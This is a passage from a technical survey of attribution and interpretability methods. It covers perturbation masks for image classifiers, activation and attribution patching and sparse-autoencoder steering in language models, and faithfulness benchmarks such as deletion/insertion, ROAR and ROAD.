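These restrictions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) uses similar restrictions in its mask method, I-GOS. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), I-GOS still tended to find masks that "break" important features without covering them, so deleting the marked region lowered the output, but keeping only that region did not give a confident prediction. The problem was worse at higher resolutions.

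The search has also already run the network on the final masked image, so the mask's success on that image is not a new prediction. A real test uses deletions that the mask was not fitted to. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks using blur, smoothed them, turned them into on-off regions and used these to delete parts of 5,000 photographs with blur, a constant colour or random noise. The class probability fell quickly with all three, which is good evidence that the masks usually mark regions the network needs.

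### Fixing the area first

The restricted objective adds up an output, an area and a measure of roughness. These have no common unit, so two masks found with different prices are hard to compare. Fong and colleagues removed the trade-off in 2019 by fixing the area. For a fraction a of the image, they look for the mask

m_a = the smooth mask of area a that maximizes Φ(m ⊗ x)

where Φ is the class score before softmax. They then look for the smallest area that reaches a chosen threshold Φ₀:

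a* = min { a : Φ(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀ }

They call the result an extremal perturbation and usually set Φ₀ to the score of the unaltered photograph. A small region can reach that score because the rest of the picture may lower the score for the class. For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15 per cent of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

If a*, the area of the smallest successful mask, is 20 per cent of the picture, then no smooth mask covering less can reach the threshold. One mask thus describes a whole family of perturbations, as the 30-degree rule describes all smaller rotations.

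This inference holds only if the search finds the best mask at each area and tries every smaller area. Most of the experiments used only six areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. If the 20 per cent mask succeeds and the 10 per cent mask fails, a 15 per cent mask might also have succeeded. A reported a* is therefore the smallest area at which the program found a successful mask, and the true minimum may be lower.

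Keeping the area fixed during a gradient search takes a trick. Simply adding up the mask values would allow a uniformly grey mask to pass as a small one. Fong and colleagues instead sort the values from lowest to highest and compare them with an ideal list r_a, which has zeros for the deleted share and ones for the rest:

R_a(m) = ‖ sort(m) − r_a ‖²

For five pixels and an area of 40 per cent, the ideal list is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0) becomes (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) after sorting, and its penalty is 0.10. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the same total but a penalty of 1.20. The penalty therefore pushes each value towards 0 or 1, while the score determines which pixels to keep. The penalty's weight is as large as the computation can handle, so it acts almost as a hard limit.

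Smoothing needs a similar adjustment. Ordinary blurring replaces each mask value with a weighted average, so an isolated value of 1 with the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and no pixel stays fully kept. Fong and colleagues take the largest weighted value instead of the average:

m(u) = maxᵥ k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the mask before smoothing and k is a bump with the value 1 at its centre. If k is (0.5, 1, 0.5), an isolated 1 in m̄ becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5), so that pixel stays fully kept. The smoothed mask cannot change faster than the bump does.

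Fong and colleagues also asked whether larger masks always give higher scores. The best mask at 10 per cent might score higher than the best at 20 per cent if every additional region counts against the class. In 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards a*. They conclude that the network usually accumulates visual evidence steadily.

The figure is less impressive than it looks because the comparison covers only areas below a*. With the six usual areas, an image whose a* is 5 or 10 per cent has fewer than two such masks and passes automatically. It would help to know how many images had at least two masks to compare. The exceptions are also ambiguous, since a score can fall either because the added region counts against the class or because the search missed a better mask.

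### What deletion means

Fong and Vedaldi write that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on the meaning of the changes made to the input. A mask that is optimal when the selected region is blurred may not be optimal when the region is blackened or filled with a plausible background.

A strip of four pixels with brightness values (0, 1, 0, 1) shows how much the choice of perturbation can matter. One network might respond to the strip's average brightness and another to its texture, measured as the average difference between neighbouring pixels.

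| What replaces the strip | Values | Average brightness | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Black | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong blur | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Painted-in grass | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

Blurring the strip removes the texture that the second network uses but keeps the brightness that the first one uses. A mask search based on blur would therefore mark the strip as essential to the texture network and irrelevant to the brightness network, although both depend on it. The same problem arises in photographs with a uniformly blue sky, because blurring leaves the sky blue. Blackening the sky removes the colour but can create a sharp edge. Painting in a background avoids both problems, but the result then depends on which background the painting program generates.

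A claim about the effect of a perturbation is exact as long as it names the change, as in "blurring this region with a standard deviation of 10 pixels lowers the probability to 0.1". Shortening it to "the network uses this region" makes it vague. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) makes the dependence on the change explicit by defining an explanation relative to a context, meaning whatever fills the masked part of the image, which can be another photograph. It also defines a stronger explanation that must be sufficient in several contexts, but finds no natural equivalent for necessary regions.

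In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to rank the regions of a picture so that removing the top regions lowers the class probability quickly, and adding them to a blank image raises it quickly. The training compares regions of varying size and position, which makes it harder for the ranking network to exploit single pixels. They acknowledge that their results, too, depend on the replacement image, and they average their evaluations over black, grey and blurred ones.

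### When the search stops too early

A mask has the stated meaning only if the search found the best mask. Gradient search follows the direction that immediately improves the objective, so it can stop at a mask that every small change would make worse, even though a large change would improve it. Qi and colleagues report that this happens with Fong and Vedaldi's masks.

Suppose the output is y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), the input is (1, 1), deletion means multiplying by 0, and the penalty λ is 0.1 per deleted input. The deletion objective is 1 with nothing deleted and 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 with both inputs deleted, which is much better. But lowering the first mask value to 0.9 leaves the output at 1 and adds a penalty of 0.01, so the objective rises to 1.01. The search therefore stays where it started, with nothing deleted, and the final mask wrongly suggests that no deletion would improve the objective.

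Qi and colleagues replace the gradient of the output with an average of gradients along a path from the fully deleted image to the current one, as integrated gradients does. In the example, the output changes along the first half of that path and is flat along the second half. The average slope for each mask value is 0.125, which exceeds the deletion penalty of 0.1, so the search starts deleting and continues until it has deleted both inputs. They found that their method usually needs only 10 to 20 steps, but it still stops at a local optimum in some cases.

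The masks of Schinagl and colleagues, produced in a single pass through the trained network, were not optimal for their intended purpose either. Three further training steps on the individual photograph made the probability fall faster under deletion and rise faster under insertion.

### When more than one mask is right

Even a perfect search may not give a unique answer. One example is y = max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1), where zero again stands for deletion. A useful comparison is min(x₁, x₂) at the same input.

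| Inputs kept | max(x₁, x₂) | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

For the maximum, deleting either input alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both inputs a score of zero. Keeping either input preserves the full output, so the smallest preservation mask can keep either x₁ or x₂. The output disappears only when both are deleted, so the smallest successful deletion mask has to delete both. For the minimum, preservation has to keep both inputs, while deletion can remove either.

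When a program returns only one of several equally good masks, which one it returns may depend on where the search starts. With λ = 0.3 and a starting mask of (0.6, 0.4), the preservation search for the maximum raises the larger mask value to 1 and lowers the smaller one to 0, so it keeps x₁. Starting from (0.4, 0.6), it keeps x₂. Each mask correctly shows that the input it keeps is sufficient, but neither shows that the network relied on that input and not on the other.

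The masks also depend on the penalty weight λ. Deleting both inputs adds a penalty of 2λ and lowers the output by 1, so the deletion search removes both if λ is below 0.5 and nothing if it is above. At λ = 0.6, the deletion mask marks nothing as important, while the preservation mask still keeps one input. Fixing the mask's area removes the penalty, but the result is still ambiguous. An extremal perturbation that keeps half the inputs rules out smaller masks, but it does not rule out other masks of the same size.

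How often this happens with photographs is an empirical matter. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet validation photographs into 49 patches and looked for minimal sufficient regions. A region N qualifies if

f(N) ≥ 0.9 · f(whole image)

and no smaller part of N reaches that level. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate regions at once, adds a promising patch to each and continues with the best results. For one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions were each enough for a confident prediction.

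Their counts of such regions are inconsistent. When regions may not overlap, one table gives an average of 1.87 per photograph and a most common value of 2, but another shows that 79 per cent of the photographs have only one. In the second table, about 18 per cent have two or more sufficient regions with no overlap, and about 31 per cent do if regions may share one patch. Even by these lower figures, a single mask will often leave out another sufficient region. The true number could be higher, because beam search doesn't try every combination.

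In the same experiment, beam search found a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, a fifth of the picture, for about 80 per cent of photographs. Grad-CAM and I-GOS found one for only about 50 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to I-GOS because it looks for regions whose deletion lowers the output, rather than regions that are sufficient alone.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) likewise defines an explanation as a minimal part of the image that is enough for the network to give the same top label, and computes several for each photograph. It argues that a single explanation can miss a classification error that another would reveal. Shitole and colleagues display several sufficient regions in a graph that also shows how removing individual patches lowers the network's confidence. In a study with 100 participants, people judged which of two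 partly covered photographs the network would rate higher. Those who saw these graphs did significantly better than those who saw ordinary maps.

### Masks over channels

The definition also applies to a network's internal activations, which can be deleted to find which ones the class score depends on. Fong and colleagues did this for GoogLeNet's inception4d layer, which has 528 channels of 14 by 14 positions. Their mask has one value per channel, which multiplies that channel's activations at all positions. They searched for the best mask at 21 sizes, from 1 channel to all 528, and took the smallest that reached the original class score.

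In one example, 25 channels, less than 5 per cent of the layer, were enough, and the score rose steadily as the mask kept more channels. The other 503 channels may still have had influence. Some may have supported other classes, and others may have duplicated the evidence in the 25, as x₂ does in the maximum. The mask deletes a channel by multiplying it by zero, which may produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

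A list of 25 channel numbers is hard to interpret, so Fong and colleagues generated an image whose activations matched the selected channels as closely as possible and compared it with an image generated from all the channels. The difference between the two images indicates which visual features the selected channels carry. They also averaged the masks of all validation photographs of a class and picked the channel with the highest average. Images generated for two such channels looked highly specific to their classes.

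This is closer to what Zeiler and Fergus wanted from DeConvNet, and it has the advantage of choosing channels by a measured effect. But the evidence consists of a few pictures. A stronger test would delete the channel chosen for one class and check whether that class's score falls more than other classes' scores.

### Patching activations in language models

Researchers who study language models use a related technique, activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". They then replace one component's activation in one run with its value from the other, and measure how much the output changes. If a is the original activation, a + δ the replacement and M the output of interest, such as the score for "Paris", the effect is

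Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

The difficulties with masks also arise in this setting. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that some projects replace activations with zeros, others with the average over a dataset, and others with values from another input. It cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that could occur.

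The effect of a perturbation also depends on redundancy, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. Suppose a component is active if either of two earlier components is active. Corrupting one of the two in a normal run has no effect, because the other is enough, but restoring one in a corrupted run recovers the output. If the component needs both, corrupting either has an effect, but restoring only one does not. These two cases are the maximum and the minimum from the table above. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) accordingly treats restoring as a test of sufficiency and corrupting as a test of necessity.

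Patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

This estimate is close to gradient times input, but it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two prompts instead of by the pixel values. Both methods assume that the slope is constant. If M(a) = 4a − a² and a changes from 0 to 1, the slope at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 4, but the true effect is 3.

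*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with measured effects and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice the true effects. In the case it examined closely, the output curve flattened as in the example. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways the estimate can miss an important component. The attention weights may be so close to their limits that the slope is nearly zero, or positive and negative effects may cancel.

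Adding the curvature can correct much of the error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the second-order estimate

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H contains the second derivatives of M. In the example, the second derivative is −2, so the correction is −1 and the result is exactly 3. For larger changes they divide the path into several steps, which reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and that the curvature of the patched component alone hardly predicts it.

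In an experiment on GPT-2 reported in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in attribution patching. Measuring a few effects directly may therefore be more useful than refining all the estimates.

### Predicting the effect of steering

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its effect hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to find better units, by rewriting a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

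h ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and aᵢ is how active the feature is. Nearly all the aᵢ are zero for any given text. Ablating a feature sets its aᵢ to zero, and steering adds a chosen amount to aᵢ. Both are perturbations, so they directly test any method that scores features by importance.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran such a check on GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They described the model's layer 7 with 32,768 features and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They computed SHAP values for the probes' outputs and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Then they steered 116 features one at a time and measured how the language model's score for "wonderful" changed relative to its score for "awful".

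| Rank correlation with the steering effect | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP weakly indicated which features had large effects but did not reliably indicate whether a feature's effect was positive or negative. The two correlations for size remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, no individual result remained significant after correction across all the sets. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another far better than any of them agreed with the measured effects.

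The SHAP values describe the probe, but the effects came from the language model, so the mismatch does not show that the SHAP values are wrong. They are exact for a linear probe. The mismatch instead shows that the probe and the language model rely on different features, or on the same features in different ways.

The near-zero correlation for direction may also have a simpler cause. For the linear probe, the average SHAP value of feature j equals

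wⱼ · (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Both sets of sentences are random samples of the same film reviews, so the difference, including its sign, is mostly chance. If a feature with weight 2 has averages of 0.30 and 0.33, its score is −0.06, and with the averages exchanged it would be +0.06. Steering the feature has the same effect either way. This would explain why the probe's weights predicted direction much better than SHAP values built from those weights.

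The correlation for size may have a related weakness, because part of it could reflect the scale of the activations. Features with large activations tend to have large average SHAP values, and Xie and Al-Moubayed steered each feature in proportion to its usual activation.

SHAP values for individual sentences avoid the averaging problem, but they correlated only weakly with the direction of the ablation effect for the linear probe (0.14 on average, among the features active in a sentence). A feature may also contribute coherently to a model's behaviour without always pushing the output in the same direction, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues.

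In a second experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the edit added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above an unchanged one in 79 per cent of comparisons. When the edit removed a single sentiment word, the figure was 52 per cent, hardly better than chance. They suggest that removing a word may slightly change many features.

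Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, obtained much better predictions by taking gradients through the language model itself. They define a feature's attribution as the expected effect of a specified edit, calculated from the model's gradient in the direction of that edit. They tested this on four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The gradient predicted the correct sign for 91 to 97 per cent of single-feature ablations that had any effect, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe.

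The probe's figures are below 50 per cent, probably because it often predicts no change. It uses only the final position in the text, so it predicts no effect for a feature that was active only earlier. The gradient also closely matched the effect of small steering steps, but a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, so this is weaker evidence than the ablations, which remove a feature's whole activation.

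Guo and colleagues also prove that no statistic computed only from observed activations and outputs can determine an intervention's effect in general. Two models can give identical outputs on every activation in the data and still respond differently when an edit produces activations not found there. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a standard importance method ranked first barely changed this probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. A single backward pass had closely predicted both results.

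## Tests that remove the highlighted evidence

Researchers usually have no correct attribution map to compare a map with, but they can test it by running the network on altered copies of the image. If the map ranks patches of the image by importance, hiding the top-ranked patches should change the output more than hiding the lowest-ranked ones.

### Four scores that can disagree

The most common versions are the deletion and insertion scores, which Schinagl and colleagues trace to Petsiuk and colleagues. One sorts the N pixels or patches by attribution and averages the class probability f over all cut-off points k from 1 to N:

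deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(image with the top k replaced)

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ f(blank image with the top k restored)

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, credit two related tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to DeYoung and colleagues. Both use a chosen cut-off k instead of the whole curve:

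comprehensiveness = f(whole input) − f(input without the top k)

sufficiency = f(whole input) − f(top k alone)

Here a good map has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency value near zero.

Suppose a network recognizes a cat mainly by its ears. Its probability for "cat" is 0.1, plus 0.6 if at least one ear is visible, plus 0.2 if the tail is visible. The sofa makes no difference. Map 1 ranks the patches as left ear, right ear, tail, sofa. Map 2 ranks them as left ear, tail, right ear, sofa.

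| Patches removed or restored | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Map 2, deletion | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Map 1, insertion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Map 2, insertion | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Map 1 scores better on deletion and map 2 on insertion. With a cut-off of two patches, map 1 also scores better on comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.2) and map 2 on sufficiency (0 against 0.2). Both maps give correct information, because hiding both ears is necessary to stop the network from recognizing the cat, but an ear and the tail are enough for full confidence.

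Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how a map ranks the patches. A map with the values (10, 9, 8, 0) gets the same scores as one with (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), although a viewer would read them very differently. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the scores also favour methods that replace parts of the image in the same way as the test. For example, a mask optimized to work with blur has an advantage in a test that blurs.

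### Missing evidence or a strange picture

Replacing the highlighted pixels with grey produces a photograph unlike any in the training data. If the class probability then falls, the network may have lost evidence it needed, or it may handle such photographs badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to name the object was still there, but the original network could not use it.

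Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that, without retraining, a completely wrong ranking passes the test.

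In their formula for the data, all 16 features share a strong noise signal, so a model can use an uninformative feature to cancel the noise in an informative one. For example, if x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, then x₂ alone contains no information about z, but a model that computes x₁ − x₂ needs it to recover z. The original model may therefore have depended on the 12 features, in which case a map that marked them would have been faithful to it. Retraining measures how much information about the label is left in the data, which can differ from what a particular model uses.

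### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts as a better map.

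They tested 18 ways of computing a map on ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), and trained five networks for each condition. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after they removed 90 per cent of the pixels.

| Pixels ranked by | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
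| Random order | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but their figures contain small exceptions. On Birdsnap, for instance, guided backpropagation beat the random ranking by 1.6 points when 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the basic methods. On Food 101, networks still reached 83.14 per cent accuracy without the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest.

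The methods in the last two rows of the table also average over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. The pixels removed using these two methods covered whole objects, while those removed using the basic methods were scattered.

The basic methods may have done poorly partly because the ranking keeps the signs of their scores. A signed ranking removes the most positive pixels first and the most negative last, so the final 10 per cent contains the strongest evidence against the class, which a new network can use just as well. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, which removes their signs, all three basic methods did slightly better than random.

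The reverse experiment fits this account. On Birdsnap, keeping only the 10 per cent of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest gave an accuracy of 62.64 per cent, against 37.24 per cent for a random tenth. Keeping only the lowest-ranked 10 per cent gave 60.30 per cent, against 38.12 per cent for a random tenth. The ranking therefore looks excellent when the test keeps the top pixels and worse than random when the test removes them, because the pixels at both ends of the ranking preserve the information a new network needs.

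### When the retrained network switches evidence

A more basic objection is that ROAR scores a map of one network by the accuracy of another. For example, a dataset could have three yes-or-no features, where A and B always equal the correct label and C matches it 75 per cent of the time. If the original network computes A + 0.1·C, it does not use B, so the correct ranking is A, C, B.

Removing the top two features of this ranking leaves B. The retrained network switches to B and is right every time, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. A map with the order A, B, C wrongly places B above C, but it gets a better score because removing its top two features leaves only C, and accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

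Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a map's quality. To address this, they test several levels of removal and look for a sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy of a feature disappears. This helps if the map ranks all the copies highly. In the example, a correct map ranks the unused copy last, so accuracy drops only when nothing is left. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, as the 63.53 per cent accuracy with a tenth of the pixels shows.

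They also argue that if accuracy does drop, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample. The input is two random bits, and the label equals the first. Half of the maps mark the first bit and half mark the second, depending on which one the model is said to use. Removing the marked bit leaves the label readable in half the cases. If every map instead marks the first bit, the label becomes unreadable and the ROAR score improves, although the maps now contain no information about the model.

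### What the shape of the holes gives away

On Birdsnap, accuracy with guided backpropagation rose from 55.47 per cent with half the pixels removed to 59.76 per cent with 90 per cent removed. The remaining pixels are hard to use as an explanation for this rise, because removing more pixels cannot add information to those that are left. However, it does change the outline of the removed region, which can itself identify the class.

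Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analyse this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good map marks the object and the test cuts it out. A retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

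They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If all missing pixels have the same colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the class information in the mask.

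To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained networks on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy reached almost 80 per cent for one method, compared with 85 per cent for the full images.

One remedy is to fill the holes so that the mask is hard to see. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves all the equations together. The method also adds a little noise to the filled pixels so that a network cannot learn to recognize the averages.

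They tested the effect on eight variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Each number is the rank correlation between two tests' rankings of the eight methods.

| Tests compared | Fixed colour | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
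| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, integrated gradients averaged by SmoothGrad ranked worst of four variants in the test that removed the most important pixels first, and best in the test that removed the least important first. A leak would produce this reversal because it keeps accuracy high whichever pixels are removed, and high accuracy counts against a map in the first test but for it in the second.

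Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the order any more. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per method instead of about 65 minutes. It also avoids the redundancy objection to ROAR, because it runs the original network, which cannot switch from A to B.

The higher correlations show that the tests have become more consistent, but a shared bias can also make tests agree. The fill-in also works best for scattered pixels. Inside a large hole, it produces a smooth blur that may be as unlike the network's training images as a grey patch is.

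### A preference for blurry maps

Song and colleagues found a bias of this kind. They smoothed attribution maps before testing them, either with a Gaussian blur or by giving each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. Neither operation uses the network, so by the data processing inequality, the smoothed map cannot contain more information about the network than the original.

The experiment covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, for a total of 81 comparisons. Taking the highest neighbouring score improved the ROAR result in 74 comparisons and the ROAD result in 76. The Gaussian blur improved them in 76 and 78, respectively. Many of the individual differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

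*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed that method's maps. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

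An improvement after smoothing can be genuine. If a gradient map is a noisy record of which regions matter, blurring it may well produce a better ranking of regions, even though blurring adds no information. Averaging several noisy measurements adds none either, yet the average can be a better estimate.

A second experiment by Song and colleagues rules this out as the whole explanation, because its masks were chosen without using any network. On photographs of 200 bird species, they removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, and then retrained the network. With half the picture removed, accuracy was 71 per cent for pixels and 28 per cent for rectangles. With 90 per cent removed, it was 62 per cent for pixels and 5 per cent for rectangles. A large rectangle can cover the whole bird, whereas removing scattered pixels leaves neighbouring pixels from which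 a network can guess what is missing.

The size of the pieces removed can therefore matter far more than the differences between attribution methods. In the ROAR results on Birdsnap, the three basic methods were only about 4 points apart. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both removed whole objects, so their success on ImageNet, where accuracy fell to around 10 per cent, may reflect good maps, compact holes or both.

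### Replacement values and target classes in a medical test

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how such choices affect maps of breast MRI scans. Their transformer classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They computed deletion scores, where lower is better, for several attribution methods on 116 test scans. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or used attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch at all and so needs no replacement value. The black and white values were far outside the range of the real scans.

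| Patches ranked by | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout, which weights attention by the gradient of a class score, scored best with black patches, and Grad-CAM scored best with white ones and with the darkest value. These differences are well within the margin of error, so they are weak evidence that the ranking really changed. With black patches, a random deletion order scored about as well as any method, and better than HiResCAM. All the black-patch scores are close to one third, the probability a three-class model assigns to each class when it rates them equally likely. Black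 patches apparently disrupted the model so much that their location hardly mattered. With attention masking, every method clearly beat the random order.

The choice of class had a larger effect on the ranking. Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, to compare them fairly with attention maps that ignore the class. Grad-CAM's deletion score with attention masking, where lower is better, rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which moved it from joint first to last. Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by class gradients, now had the best score, 0.403. The averaged versions also use the absolute values of the gradients, so some of the change may come from discarding their signs.

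Poolpol and colleagues mention that results can also depend on whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct class, but they did not test this. This choice could matter here because the model was right in only 57 per cent of cases. If the model misclassifies a benign lesion as malignant, hiding the evidence for "malignant" may raise the probability of "benign". A map that faithfully explains the prediction would then score badly in a test that tracks the correct class.

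Even scores from a single test require careful interpretation. For GMAR, another attention-based method, the study reports a deletion score of 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, apparently for the same setting.

### Faithful to which interventions

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, propose to write these choices into the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful relative to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It has to meet two conditions:

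- **Agreement.** For every intervention in the family, the change in output that the scores predict differs from the observed change by at most ξ.
- **Validity.** The model's training included, or explicitly prepared it for, inputs altered in this way.

The output max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1) shows why the family has to be part of the definition. Occlusion gives both inputs a score of 0, which is correct for deleting one input at a time. The sum of the scores predicts no change when both inputs are deleted, but the output falls by 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the map is therefore faithful to single deletions but not to double ones. The tolerance matters too, since a loose enough one would make any map faithful.

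The validity condition deals with unfamiliar inputs. ROAR trains a second network on the altered images so that they are familiar, but this network may rely on different evidence from the first. Madsen and colleagues instead train the model on incomplete inputs from the start and then explain that same model. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore words replaced by a mask symbol, so masking a word to measure its importance produces the kind of text it saw throughout training.

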